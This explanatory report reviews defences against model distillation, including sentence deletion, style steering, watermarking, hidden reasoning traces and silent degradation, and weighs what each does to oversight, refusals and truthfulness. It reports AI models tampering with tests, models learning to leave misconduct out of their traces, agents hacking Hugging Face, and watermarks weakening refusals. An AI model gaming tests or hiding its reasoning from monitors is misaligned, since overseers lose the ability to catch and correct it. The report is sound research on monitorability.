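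TARS, the method in *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Hartman, Choraria and colleagues, 2026), deletes sentences, which is simpler than rewriting them. It removes what earlier researchers called thought anchors, the sentences that most influence the rest of the reasoning. Some of a model's attention heads, the components that determine which earlier text affects the next token, repeatedly attend to a few sentences. TARS scores each sentence by the attention it receives from these heads. It also sorts sentences by type, deleting expressions of uncertainty first, then plans, then self-checks. It never removes the problem statement or the final answer, so the teacher's accuracy cannot change.

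Students' accuracy fell further as Hartman and colleagues deleted more sentences, from 5 up to 30 per trace. In one of their tests against an adapting copier, the copier asked each question four times and kept the longest reply. This helped against Antidistillation Sampling but not against TARS, where it sometimes harmed the student further. But even the longest of the four replies has sentences missing, so a copier might do better by asking another model to fill in the gaps.

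Ngo and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Antidistillation is Cheap*, propose changing the style of the reasoning instead. They build on an earlier finding that much of what small models gain from distillation comes from imitating the teacher's style. They compute a steering vector for each of four styles, as in the experiments on subliminal learning, and apply it while the teacher writes. Depending on the style, the teacher writes a rambling scratchpad, uses heavy jargon, brings in an irrelevant problem before returning to the real one, or starts with a wrong line of reasoning and then corrects itself.

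The provider applies a style only to accounts it suspects of copying, and uses a secret key to pick the style for each request so that the copier can't learn to recognise a single pattern. Ngo and Chattopadhyay report that this consistently harms student models from several families, largely preserves correct answers and makes the data harder for the copier to clean.

### Correct answers with incoherent reasoning

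Savani and colleagues print traces from their method, and the damage grows quickly as the method is applied more strongly. At a setting that leaves the teacher with 82% accuracy, the trace for a problem about saving for a wallet is a normal solution with a few stray words. At a setting that leaves it with 28%, a trace about jaguars and beetles mixes English with Chinese characters, contains made-up words and repeats fragments at length.

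One trace from between these settings, with the teacher at 71%, is for a question about a painter who sold eight large paintings at $60 each and four small ones at $30 each last month, and twice as much this month. The reasoning opens with unrelated words, including "fiber" repeated many times. Next comes an apology and a claim that the assistant isn't designed to help with painting prices because its main job is to handle XML-RPC, a kind of computer request. The trace ends by referring the user to OpenAI, although the teacher is a DeepSeek model. The answer section then adds $480 and $120, doubles the total and correctly gives $1,200.

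Dao and colleagues call this pattern "anti-distillation hacking", in which the final answer stays right while the intermediate reasoning degenerates in ways that make it hard to learn from. The problem comes from what the method optimises, not from the model cheating, as the name might suggest. The sampling formula rewards tokens that are likely and that harm the stand-in, but it doesn't measure whether the argument holds together. Testing only the final answers won't reveal when it doesn't.

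Accuracy scores may also make these methods look better than they are, because the researchers help the model to finish. Ma and colleagues append the words "Final Answer" and an opening bracket to each trace and let the model complete it, a technique they credit to Savani and colleagues. Dao and colleagues do the same. A customer whose reply is stuck in a loop doesn't get this help. In one of the CALA traces that Dao and colleagues print, the reasoning is about a thousand blank lines, and the model's answer after this prompt is wrong.

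Repetition seems to be the most common fault. Hartman and colleagues counted about 600 repeated tokens in an average trace from Antidistillation Sampling and judged 59% of the text meaningless. Ma and colleagues found long repetitions in DOGe's traces too. These had a perplexity of 1.42, compared with 2.33 for the original traces, because repeated phrases are easy to predict. A copier who discards only surprising text would therefore keep them.

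The severity of these faults depends on the settings, which rival teams chose in these comparisons. When Hartman and colleagues reran Antidistillation Sampling on GSM8K, even the mildest version cut the teacher's accuracy from 88.9% to 38.6%, but Dao and colleagues ran it without any such loss. The comparisons show that strong settings ruin the text, but they don't establish that the 59% figure is typical of the method.

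### What a reader may come to believe

An unreadable trace leaves the user without an explanation, but it is unlikely to deceive anyone. For example, a user who reads that a question about paintings concerns "fiber" will know that something has gone wrong.

An incomplete trace is more misleading, because the reader may not notice the gap. TARS deletes expressions of uncertainty first. Hartman and colleagues choose them because they shape the reasoning without adding facts or calculations, so the trace still makes sense without them. But a sentence such as "Wait, I made a mistake" shows the user which step to check. Without it, the model looks more confident than it was, even though it wrote every remaining sentence. In the earlier example of the coding assistant, the admission that changing the expected figure in the test is quicker would probably count as a plan, so TARS would delete it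 among the first sentences.

A false trace contains something untrue about the problem or about how the model solved it, such as the claim to be an XML-RPC assistant. Some falsehoods are deliberate. Ma and colleagues also use rewriting to insert a watermark, a secret association that lets the provider recognise a copy later. In their main experiment, the rewriter hides the statement "x137 = 666" in a tenth of the traces. By asking the suspected copy five questions, they identified an 8-billion-parameter student in every trial, with no false alarms. But the watermark puts an irrelevant, unfounded statement in reasoning that a customer may be trying to follow.

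The styles that Ngo and Chattopadhyay use can mislead readers by adding artificial doubt, whereas TARS hides real doubt. A steered model does write a wrong line of reasoning before correcting it, but only because the provider pushed it to. A reader could wrongly conclude that the problem is tricky or that the model was unsure. Both methods make the trace a worse guide to when to trust the answer.

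Errors are harder to spot in fluent reasoning than in garbled reasoning. Savani and colleagues print a second trace for the painter question, produced by ordinary sampling at a high temperature. The teacher's accuracy is almost the same in both settings. The second trace reads well, but it swaps the numbers of large and small paintings and arrives at $960. The answer section then gives the correct figure, $1,200. A user who read only the reasoning would have no obvious reason to doubt it. Because this trace was produced without any defence, it shows that correct answers can accompany faulty reasoning even without antidistillation.

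The timing of the alteration also matters. Antidistillation Sampling, DOGe, CALA and the steered styles change the text as the model writes it, and the model then uses that text to reach its answer. Readers therefore see the text the model worked from, but the provider has no cleaner version for its own overseers to read. Rewriting and TARS edit a finished trace, so the provider can keep the original for its overseers, but its customers read a version that played no part in producing the answer.

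### The case for fluent alterations

Defenders of these methods reply that the newer ones keep traces usable, and ratings by language models mostly support this. The table gives the overall ratings on a scale from 1 to 5. Ma and colleagues used different judges from Hartman and colleagues, so each rating can be compared only with the same team's rating of unaltered traces.

| Method and test | Unaltered | Altered |
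|---|---|---|
| Antidistillation Sampling, MATH (Ma and colleagues) | 4.01 | 2.71 |
| DOGe, MATH (Ma and colleagues) | 4.01 | 2.40 |
| Rewriting with the best instruction, MATH (Ma and colleagues) | 4.01 | 3.83 |
| TARS, 5 sentences deleted, MATH (Hartman and colleagues) | 4.62 | 4.34 |
| TARS, 30 sentences deleted, MATH (Hartman and colleagues) | 4.62 | 2.56 |
| TARS, 5 sentences deleted, GSM8K (Hartman and colleagues) | 4.89 | 4.68 |
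| TARS, 20 sentences deleted, GSM8K (Hartman and colleagues) | 4.89 | 1.16 |

Light deletion and careful rewriting do far less damage to the text than the earlier methods. Hartman and colleagues add that trace summaries, the common alternative, can also introduce errors and leave out key steps. A provider might reasonably argue that a slightly edited trace is more useful to customers than a summary or no trace at all.

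The scores don't show whether a person can follow the reasoning. The rewriter was instructed to obscure the trace for non-specialists, and the judge that rated the result 3.73 out of 5 for readability was a language model trained on technical text. A student with a homework question might score it very differently. TARS loses fluency quickly on short problems, where 20 sentences can be most of the reasoning.

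The aim of avoiding detection creates a deeper conflict with honesty. Hartman and colleagues define a good defence as a choice of altered traces $D$ that solves

$$\max_{D \in \mathcal B}\ \inf_{A \in \mathcal F}\ \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathcal L(A(D); x)\big]$$

Here $A$ is any method in the set $\mathcal F$ that the copier might use to train a student on $D$, and $\mathcal L$ is the student's loss. The provider wants even the copier's best method to fail. The set $\mathcal B$ contains only alterations that are hard to detect, since a copier who can recognise altered traces can discard them. But an honest user also won't be able to recognise altered traces if the copier can't.

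Ngo and Chattopadhyay accept this for suspected copiers, whom they want to keep paying for bad data in what they call a "covert trap". They leave the detector's accuracy to others, and the harm to honest users depends on how often a provider flags them by mistake. A provider that alters everyone's traces could remove much of the deception by announcing it, but readers would still not know which steps to rely on. Marking each deletion would show both readers and copiers where the gaps are.

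### What the studies measured

Faithfulness, the degree to which a trace reflects how the model reached its answer, matters most to an overseer. The main measures in the five studies do not include faithfulness, refusals, or truthfulness beyond accuracy on mathematics and knowledge tests. Savani and colleagues measured accuracy and printed examples. Ma and colleagues added perplexity and judge scores for coherence, naturalness and readability. Hartman and colleagues compared altered traces with the originals in wording, meaning and length, and had a judge rate their coherence, fluency and completeness. Ngo and Chattopadhyay set out to assess the strength of the defence, the usefulness of the model and the running cost. This gap is central because a method could do well on all these measures and still remove every sign of misconduct from a trace.

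Dao and colleagues came closest by checking traces by hand. They took 50 GSM8K problems, mixed the CALA traces with those from Antidistillation Sampling and hid which method had produced each one. A trace passed if its steps were correct, its answer followed from them and it left out nothing needed to verify the result. Both methods were set so that the teacher was right about 79% of the time. Of the 50 traces from each method, 36 passed for CALA and 31 for Antidistillation Sampling. Among traces with correct answers, the reasoning failed in 6 of 42 for CALA and 9 of 40 for Antidistillation Sampling. The difference between the methods could easily be due to chance.

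The check included no unaltered traces, so it can't show how many of these failures the defences caused. Dao and colleagues also point out that valid reasoning need not be faithful. A trace can give a sound derivation unrelated to how the model found the answer.

A more direct test would use tasks on which a model sometimes cheats, such as coding problems where it can edit the tests. Researchers could give an overseer the original and altered traces and compare how often it catches the cheating in each. If the defence acts while the model writes, researchers would need separate runs with and without it, since the defence might also change how often the model cheats.

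## Do small changes to output probabilities weaken refusals and truthfulness?

Several of the methods that alter reasoning traces change the probability of every token, including the words that begin a refusal. Probability theory limits the effect of small changes, but the limit is weaker than it sounds, so it gives less support than a provider might expect to the argument that the changes are too small to matter.

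### How far a behaviour can shift

Let $P(y)$ be the probability that the original model gives the complete reply $y$ to a prompt, and $Q(y)$ the probability after the alteration. The total variation distance between them is

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_y \left|P(y)-Q(y)\right|$$

This equals the largest change in the probability of any set of replies. Refusals are one such set, so the chance of a refusal cannot change by more than this distance. The same holds for false answers, or for any other behaviour that one can recognise from the reply. Pinsker's inequality then gives

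$$\left|P(\text{refusal})-Q(\text{refusal})\right| \le \mathrm{TV}(P,Q) \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)}$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log(P(y)/Q(y))$ over replies from the original model, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. The divergence for a whole reply is the sum of the average divergences at each token, so small changes at individual tokens add up.

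Suppose a reply has 200 tokens and the alteration adds 0.0001 nats of KL divergence at each, for a total of 0.02 nats. The probability of a refusal can change by at most the square root of half the total, which is 0.1, or 10 percentage points. A model that refuses a request 95% of the time would therefore still refuse it at least 85% of the time. At 0.01 nats per token, the total is 2 nats and the limit is 100 percentage points, so the calculation no longer guarantees any refusals.

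How much refusals change within the 0.02-nat limit depends on which word choices the method alters. If it alters only choices such as "big" or "large", refusals don't change. But if the whole change falls on the first word, where the model chooses between "I" (as in "I can't help with that") and "Sure", the refusal rate could fall from 95% to about 89%. Only an experiment can show which of these cases a given method is closer to.

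### What watermarks did to refusals

The most direct evidence comes from watermarks, which leave a statistical trace in a model's text so that the model's owner can later recognise the text. Verma, Phan and Trivedi (2025) tested two watermarks in *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models*.

The KGW watermark uses the preceding tokens and a secret key to divide the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, then adds a fixed amount $\delta$ to the logit of every green token. A detector with the key counts the green tokens. In the examples that Verma and colleagues show, a quarter of the vocabulary is green and $\delta$ is 2, which multiplies the odds of a green token against a red one by 7.4. Where many tokens are equally likely, this raises the green share from 25% to 71%, a KL divergence of 0.45 nats. Five such positions are enough to make the bound above uninformative.

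The Gumbel watermark leaves the probabilities $p_k$ alone and replaces the random draw. It computes a noise value $g_k$ for each token $k$ from the key and the preceding tokens, and picks

$$x = \arg\max_k\left[\log p_k + g_k\right]$$

Averaged over all possible keys, each token appears exactly as often as it would without the watermark. Researchers call such a watermark distortion-free.

This evidence is indirect because watermarks are meant to trace copying, not to make text harder to learn from. Both watermarks also favour tokens without regard to meaning, whereas Antidistillation Sampling favours tokens that would make a student model trained on them perform worse. Its effect on refusals could therefore be larger or smaller than that of the watermarks.

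Verma and colleagues tested four models with about 4 to 8 billion parameters, and later three with 14 to 27 billion. They gave the models 3,819 harmful prompts and 680 harmless ones that look harmful, such as "How to kill a Python process". The table shows the changes in the four smaller models.

| Model | Watermark | Needless refusals | Unsafe replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | KGW | +14.2% | Fewer |
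| Phi-3-Mini | Gumbel | +43.5% | Fewer |
| Qwen2-7B | KGW | −7.0% | +1.2% |
| Qwen2-7B | Gumbel | −9.1% | +3.9% |
| Llama 8B and Mistral 7B | Both | Stable (0.4%) | More |

It is unclear from their text whether these are percentage points or relative changes, so the directions are more informative than the sizes. Phi-3-Mini looked safer only because it refused more requests of every kind. In the other models, the watermarks weakened refusals. For example, the unwatermarked Llama model declined to explain how to commit insider trading without getting caught, while the version with KGW offered steps as a "thought experiment". KGW added up to 200 unsafe replies about economic harm and 75 about malware in some models.

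Watermarking also affected refusals in the larger models. Qwen2.5-14B became overcautious under KGW, while a 24B Mistral model and a 27B Gemma model gave more unsafe replies under both watermarks. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, both watermarks lowered the scores of all four smaller models, KGW more than Gumbel. Of the larger models, only Mistral became much less truthful.

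These tests used a temperature of 1, and the damage was noticeable only above 0.6. Many services use a temperature of around 0.7, so the damage would probably be smaller there.

Watermarks also make a model less fluent, which might explain all this. Verma and colleagues tested that explanation by generating several watermarked replies to each prompt and keeping the most fluent one, measured by lowest perplexity. Choosing these replies didn't improve scores from a reward model (a model trained on human preferences to rate replies) under KGW, and improved them slightly under Gumbel. Fluency is therefore a poor guide to safety here, but the test doesn't fully separate the two because the researchers didn't compare watermarked replies with equally fluent unwatermarked ones.

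### Why models move in opposite directions

Verma and colleagues point out that the green list is chosen without regard to meaning, so words needed for a refusal may end up on the red list. They suggest that this happens more often in models with strong safety training and makes those models overcautious. The suggestion is hard to follow because safety training can't affect which words a pseudorandom process puts on the red list, and having a refusal word there should make refusals rarer.

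The arithmetic of the watermark suggests a simpler account. Suppose a model opens its reply to a harmful request with "I" 95% of the time, leading to a refusal, and with "Sure" 5% of the time. With a quarter of the vocabulary green and $\delta = 2$, the possibilities are:

| Colours | How often | Chance of "Sure" |
|---|---|---|
| "I" red, "Sure" green | 19% | 28% |
| "I" green, "Sure" red | 19% | 0.7% |
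| Both the same | 62% | 5% |

The average is 8.5%. Random colours weaken a strong tendency because its probability can fall further than it can rise. By the same calculation, a model that refuses a harmless request 5% of the time would instead refuse it 8.5% of the time.

But the colours may not average out in practice. The tokens just before a reply are usually the same chat markers in every conversation. If the watermark looks only at those, then under one key "I" has the same colour at the start of every reply, and the watermark consistently pushes the model towards refusing or complying. Another model family divides text into different tokens, so it would get a different random assignment of colours. The Gumbel watermark has the same weakness, because its noise for the first word would also be the same every time. This account is an inference from how the watermarks work. Testing each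 model with many keys would check it, but Verma and colleagues report no such test.

### Changed dates and invented drugs

Two studies from 2026 examined the effect on truthfulness more closely, though neither repeated the refusal tests. In *Invisible Ink, Visible Lies*, Ye, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave models a passage containing the answer to a question and compared their accuracy with and without a watermark. They adjusted each watermark until a detector caught a set share of watermarked texts while wrongly flagging 1% of unwatermarked texts. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy an 8-billion-parameter Llama model lost on 1,000 questions.

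| Watermark | 50% caught | 90% caught | 98% caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| KGW | 2.1 | 12.9 | 22.3 |
| SWEET | 2.3 | 15.0 | 23.1 |
| GumbelSoft | 2.0 | 8.3 | 18.2 |
| DiPmark | 0.7 | 6.8 | 8.7 |
| Gumbel | 0.6 | 3.7 | 5.5 |
| SynthID-style | 0.5 | 2.7 | 4.8 |

Mistral and Qwen models lost similar amounts. KGW harmed numbers and dates most, because a wrong date can read as well as the right one, as with "May 21" and "May 12".

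When Ye, Hu and colleagues switched KGW off for tokens that carry facts from the passage, the loss at the 90% level fell from 12.9 points to 2.4. The remaining errors became more common later in the reply, because the watermarked words already written drew attention away from the passage. Strengthening the model's attention to the relevant facts cut the loss to 0.9 points. The researchers readjusted the watermark each time, so detection did not suffer.

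DiPmark and the Gumbel watermark should not lower accuracy when results are averaged over keys. In *Marking the Wrong Symptoms*, Rieff, Staab and colleagues (2026) tested watermarks on medical text and found that DiPmark, under one fixed key, significantly increased the share of a Phi-4 model's answers that were correct but rested on faulty reasoning. They note that the guarantee holds only on average over keys, and only if the same context does not recur. Both conditions matter for the account of refusals above.

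Their study also shows that an accuracy test can miss the damage. With a version of the SynthID watermark that distorts probabilities, Phi-4's accuracy on medical exam questions fell by only 3.2 points, but correct answers with faulty reasoning rose from 11.4% to 26.3%. Watermarked replies mentioned drugs that do not exist, such as "Pentaprazole" instead of pantoprazole. Two physicians helped validate the language model that did the grading.

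Rieff and colleagues found that watermarking a model's reasoning trace made its output up to 69% longer and its reasoning worse. Watermarking only the final answer avoided both problems. Many defences against copying also alter the trace, so they may do similar harm.

### Refusals at high temperature

Temperature offers another comparison, since raising it flattens all the probabilities. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on the prompts that each one refuses when it always picks its most probable token. At a temperature of 2, the models still refused 91.9% of these prompts on average (range 84% to 98%). With ten replies drawn per prompt, between 14.5% and 38% of the prompts, depending on the model, got at least one coherent non-refusal.

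Milder changes seem to matter less. *SORRY-Bench* (2024) found no significant difference in refusals between a temperature of 0.7 and always picking the most probable token. However, it compared overall refusal rates, which can stay the same when some prompts switch from refusal to compliance and others switch back.

Howard and colleagues also propose a safeguard in which the model first starts a reply using its most probable tokens. If this reply develops into a refusal, the user receives it. Otherwise, the model discards it and samples a new reply at high temperature. The safeguard raised the share of refusals preserved to 98.3% and increased the typical waiting time for other requests by 2.2% to 4.3%.

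A provider could put the same check in front of a defence against copying, although nobody in these studies has tried it. This would weaken the protection only a little, because a copier learns nothing about programming or mathematics from an unaltered refusal. Exempting facts, as Ye, Hu and colleagues do, would weaken it more, because a copier can learn from correct names and numbers.

### Choosing the best of several replies

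Verma and colleagues repair the damage after it has happened. Their method, Alignment Resampling, draws $n$ watermarked replies to the prompt $x$ and returns the one that a reward model $R$ scores highest:

$$y^* = \arg\max_{y_i} R(x, y_i), \qquad i = 1, \dots, n$$

Let $\varepsilon$ be the average reward lost to the watermark and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the scores. If the scores follow a normal distribution and the replies are independent, then

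$$\mathbb{E}\left[R(x,y^*)\right] - \mathbb{E}_P\left[R(x,y)\right] \ge \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\pi \log 2}}\sqrt{\log n} - \varepsilon$$

The first term on the right is $0.56\sigma$ for two replies and $0.80\sigma$ for four. Two replies are therefore enough to recover the average reward if the watermark lowers it by less than about half a standard deviation.

The best of four watermarked replies was at least as truthful as the unwatermarked model's replies for all four smaller models, and nearly as truthful for the larger ones. Unsafe replies and needless refusals both fell, often below the unwatermarked model's levels. Using a second reward model gave similar results, except that Phi-3-Mini refused slightly more harmless requests under KGW. The watermark remained detectable, and detection error rates changed by at most 1.5 percentage points in the three models tested.

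The comparison favours the method because it sets the best of several watermarked replies against a single unwatermarked one, and choosing among replies improves any model. By the same formula, an unwatermarked model that also picked the better of two replies would gain $0.56\sigma$, and the gap of $\varepsilon$ would remain. The provider is paying for extra computation to offset the watermark's damage.

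Generating two replies takes twice as much compute as generating one, although the model can produce them in parallel, and the reward model must score both. The Gumbel watermark also needs a change, because with a fixed key it gives the same reply every time. Verma and colleagues add a second random draw, which lowers the probability of a token from 90% to about 82%, for example, so the watermark is no longer distortion-free.

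The reward model also has to score the refusal higher than a reply that complies. If a model refuses a dangerous request 95% of the time, there is a 19% chance that at least one of four replies will comply. A reward model that gives too much weight to helpfulness would then choose the compliant reply, and drawing more replies would make this more likely.

### Does selection help the copier?

If a provider used this remedy with antidistillation, it might restore some of the training value that the defence had removed. Reward models tend to prefer clear, coherent text, which is also better for training a student. Suppose a defence leaves one reply in four clear enough to train on. If the provider generates four replies and returns the clearest, the share of useful replies a copier receives rises from 25% to 68%. A copier can already undo much of CALA's protection by filtering its traces, and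 here the provider would do the filtering for them.

Choosing among $n$ replies can't undo a defence that makes clear traces very rare, because it makes any particular reply at most $n$ times as likely. With $n = 4$, a clear trace that appears once in a million replies would appear at most four times in a million. But a defence that strong would also leave honest users with almost no clear traces.

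These figures are illustrations, since Verma and colleagues did not train a student on the selected replies. The risk depends on what the reward model scores. A provider would help the copier less if it scored replies only for safety and truthfulness, not for the clarity of the trace. It could also restrict selection to requests that look dangerous, where the preferred reply is usually a refusal, but this would not repair any loss of truthfulness on ordinary questions.

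## Who loses oversight when reasoning is hidden or answers are quietly degraded?

A provider that chooses among several replies can compare the one it sends with the ones it discards, but its customers and outside researchers can't. A provider can also try to prevent copying by hiding the reasoning trace or showing only a summary of it, or by quietly giving worse answers to accounts it suspects of copying. Both measures widen this gap. The provider's own overseers can still read everything the model wrote, so most of the loss of oversight falls on people outside the company.

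### What each group can still see

Companies typically hide the full reasoning trace from customers, as the Frontier Model Forum notes, and OpenAI shows them a summary instead. Outside evaluators sometimes see more. In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) audited what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had disclosed by mid-October 2026. They rated all three "partial" on giving outsiders access to raw traces and architectural details.

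| Group | What it typically sees | What it can't check |
|---|---|---|
| The provider | The full trace, the actions and the answer | Hiding the trace takes nothing away |
| Customers | The answer, a summary and the tool calls | Whether the summary leaves out a doubt, a guess or a sign of misconduct |
| Independent researchers | The same as customers | Whether the trace is readable and reflects how the model reached its answer |
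| Evaluators with an agreement | Sometimes raw traces, on the provider's terms | Anything outside those terms |

Customers lose the chance to catch particular mistakes. In the earlier example, the trace showed that the coding assistant had changed the test. A summariser that keeps only the main steps may leave this out, and the customer then has an accurate summary with no sign that anything is missing.

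Researchers can no longer test whether a reasoning trace is faithful. In one common test, they add a hint to a question, such as a remark that an expert favours answer C. If the hint changes the model's answer, a faithful trace should mention it. Suppose the trace mentions the hint in 60% of such cases, and the summariser keeps the mention in 80% of those. A researcher who reads only the summaries will find the hint mentioned in 48% of cases, and can't tell how many of the missing mentions were left out by the model and how many by the summariser.

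Two other tests work only on the trace itself, not on a summary of it. In one, researchers change part of the trace and check whether the model's performance falls, as it should if that part mattered. In the other, they reword the trace without changing its apparent meaning. If the model then does worse, the exact wording may have carried information that a human reader can't see.

Evaluators that have agreements with developers lose the least oversight. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, received raw reasoning traces from the developers that took part in its pilot assessment of frontier risks. Google DeepMind has said it may grant access to raw traces when an evaluator needs them for a specific purpose. But this access depends on the company whose model is being evaluated.

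### Why hiding a trace may keep it honest

When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it hid the raw trace from users and offered a serious argument that doing so improves oversight. It argued that a trace is useful for monitoring only if the model can write it freely, so a developer should not train the trace to follow content policies or please users. Without that training, a trace may contain things a company doesn't want customers to read. OpenAI also cited competitive advantage as a reason for hiding the trace.

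The danger is that a model learns to leave its misconduct out of the reasoning trace. In an invented example, a model tampers with the tests in 100 of 1,000 coding tasks, and its trace reveals the tampering in 90 of them. Customers dislike seeing this, so the developer penalises traces that reveal tampering. After this training, the model tampers in 80 tasks, and its trace reveals it in 8. Its behaviour is slightly better, but an overseer who reads the traces now catches a tenth of the cases instead of nine tenths. Davies and Bearman, citing work by Baker and colleagues, warn that penalising particular content in the trace pushes a model to hide bad intentions without giving up the behaviour.

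A developer has many reasons to apply such pressure when the trace is visible. Customers expect it to be polite and relevant, and it mustn't reveal dangerous information. For example, a model might recall how to make a poison before deciding to refuse, which does no harm if only the provider reads it. Customers don't see a hidden trace, so it doesn't have to suit them. The provider can have a second model write a summary for them, and any training to make the summary presentable then changes the second model, not the one that does the reasoning. Hiding the trace also leaves the provider an unaltered version to read, unlike defences that change the reasoning as the model writes it.

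However, hiding the trace removes only one motive for training it. A developer may still penalise traces for being too long or for mentioning a forbidden plan. It matters more whether the grader, the program or model that scores outputs during training, is given the trace at all. A grader given only the final answer can't directly reward a model for cleaning up its reasoning, but it may still affect the trace indirectly, because the same parameters produce the trace and the answer. A developer could show traces to customers and withhold them from the grader, so secrecy isn't strictly necessary to protect traces from the grader's direct influence.

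Outsiders can't tell which of these things a developer does. Davies and Bearman considered asking developers to report how much training pressure they put on the trace. They gave this measure the highest score for informativeness, 5 out of 5, and the lowest for how well outsiders could verify it. The best argument for hiding traces therefore depends on something about training that customers and researchers have to take on trust.

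The provider also has to read the traces it keeps. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI said its trace monitoring would probably have caught the activity if it had been running. The incident supports part of OpenAI's original argument, because the hidden traces apparently contained usable evidence. But when nobody else has that evidence, oversight depends heavily on one company's diligence.

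### A hidden trace can still become less useful

Hiding a model's reasoning trace doesn't guarantee that the trace remains a good guide to the model's behaviour. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is an example. In the system card published with the model in September 2026, OpenAI reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models," as Davies and Bearman record. OpenAI also reported that Astra can complete a much wider range of tasks without writing a trace and is considerably better than two earlier models at controlling what its trace contains.

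A model would probably need control over its reasoning trace to mislead an overseer on purpose, but such control is not evidence of deceit, because a model that can disguise its reasoning may not do so. Anthropic reported a slight increase in this control for Claude Mythos 5.1. Google DeepMind found no increase for Gemini 4 Argon after adjusting for trace length, though it described the model as harder to monitor than its predecessors.

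Astra's decline doesn't refute the case for hiding reasoning. Hiding a trace can protect it from pressure to look acceptable, but doesn't make the model depend on it for reasoning. Press reports attributed the decline to a "looped transformer", an architecture that lets a model do more reasoning internally before it writes anything, though OpenAI has not fully confirmed this. If the reports are right, the trace would have become less informative whether or not customers could read it.

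Outsiders learned of the decline because OpenAI chose to report it, and would have struggled to measure it themselves from summaries. OpenAI released the model anyway, despite considerable criticism. Davies and Bearman conclude that pressure on a company's reputation may not be enough to preserve monitorability.

### What providers could disclose instead

Davies and Bearman propose a compromise in which developers publish measurements of their reasoning traces and show the traces themselves only to qualified outsiders. They scored 21 possible disclosures on how informative, verifiable and practical each would be, then chose at least one for each of five conditions that monitoring depends on. Their audit gave the same result for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

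| Condition | What a developer would disclose | Current disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| The model writes a trace and needs it for complex reasoning | Raw traces and details of the architecture, to qualified outsiders | Partial |
| People can read the trace | Average readability on a scale from 0 to 4 | Partial |
| The trace reflects the model's reasoning | Results of the three tests of faithfulness | Partial |
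| A monitor catches harmful behaviour | The share of harmful behaviour that it misses | Partial |
| The trace helps the monitor | Detection rates with actions alone, the trace alone, and both | Full |

The last measurement also gives a rough estimate of how much oversight outsiders lose when the trace is hidden. Suppose a monitor that sees only an agent's actions catches 60 of 100 planted sabotage attempts, and one that also reads the trace catches 85. An outsider who can see the agent's actions but not its trace is in the first monitor's position, and will miss 25 attempts that the second monitor would catch. A good summary of the trace would help the outsider catch some of these. Anthropic found that reading the trace can also mislead a monitor, because a model's own justifications can persuade it that the model's actions are permissible.

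Access for qualified outsiders scored highest of the 21 disclosures, at 22 out of 25, and the other measurements depend on it. If a developer publishes a readability score without the traces, readers have to trust the developer's own test. Even the raw traces may be hard to follow. When OpenAI published examples from its agents in October 2026, it added plain-language "translations".

Davies and Bearman would limit access to reasoning traces to groups such as governments, accredited researchers and evaluators who work inside the companies. They accept withholding traces from everyone else because other developers could train on them and because they sometimes contain dangerous information. The limit would keep out most copiers, but somebody has to decide who qualifies, and a critic of the company may find it hard to get access.

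They also leave developers free to choose their own tests, partly to make the scores harder to game. The disadvantage showed in their audit, where the three companies defined and measured the same properties so differently that Davies and Bearman could not compare them directly. None of these disclosures helps a customer judge a particular answer. A readability score of 3.5 doesn't show whether the model guessed the dose in a reply about medicine, so a customer who needs to know has to check some other way.

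### Claude Fable 5 and its invisible limits

Hiding a model's reasoning leaves the answer unchanged, but a provider that silently degrades answers changes what people receive without telling them. Anthropic announced a silent degradation measure in June 2026 and withdrew it within days, so the arguments on both sides are on record.

Anthropic had decided to make Claude Fable 5, the public version of a model called Claude Mythos 5, less effective at helping with the development of frontier language models, such as building the software that trains a model across many machines or designing chips for it. It would do this without the customer knowing, by changing their prompt, applying steering vectors, or fine-tuning a small part of the model. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. *If Claude Fable stops helping you,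 you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the passage describing the measure from Anthropic's 319-page system card.

These invisible limits were not a defence against distillation. In the same passage, Anthropic contrasted them with its measures on cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, all of which would be visible. *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, an essay from the newsletter Interconnects, quotes Anthropic's launch announcement on how the visible measures worked. When a classifier detected a suspicious request, an older model called Claude Opus 4.8 answered in Fable's place, and Anthropic told the user. In Anthropic's early data, more than 95% of sessions had no such switch. The case is therefore good evidence of how people react to silent degradation, but not that Anthropic was using it against copiers.

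Anthropic's stated reason was that Fable could speed up other developers who might lack adequate safeguards. Anthropic's terms of service already prohibited using Claude to build competing models, but the developers it worried about most were also the most willing to break them.

The best argument for keeping the measure secret is that secrecy makes evasion harder. If senders see a notice when a request triggers the classifier, they can rephrase the request until it gets through. To compensate, the provider has to flag a wider range of requests, including more honest ones. A silent measure can be narrower because the people it targets don't get this feedback. On this reasoning, secrecy could reduce the number of honest customers who receive a worse answer.

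Quietly weakening some answers also gives more people reason to doubt the answers they get. Suppose a researcher asks Fable to fix some training code and the fix fails. The researcher can't tell whether the model made an ordinary mistake or Anthropic weakened it for this request. Everyone who works on similar problems is in the same position, including the many whose requests Anthropic never touched. The Interconnects essay says that its writer, who builds models professionally, can no longer trust Fable for that work. It also argues that the measure looks more like a way to protect Anthropic's lead than a safety policy, because Anthropic treated requests about cybersecurity and biology openly.

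By 11 June, Anthropic had replaced the invisible limits with a visible classifier like those in its other restricted areas. Willison attributes the change to widespread outrage among researchers, and Interconnects welcomed it but said it did not fully restore trust. Anthropic had disclosed the original policy but had not notified the individuals affected, so everyone else had to wonder whether they were among them.

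### Decoy tools in Claude Code

An earlier, accidental disclosure concerned copying more directly. On 31 March 2026, programmers noticed that a published package of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, contained the program's full source code. Some who examined it described a "fake tools" setting. When the setting is on, Claude Code requests that Anthropic's servers add definitions of nonexistent tools to the model's instructions. These definitions contaminate the data of anyone who records the model's traffic to train a rival.

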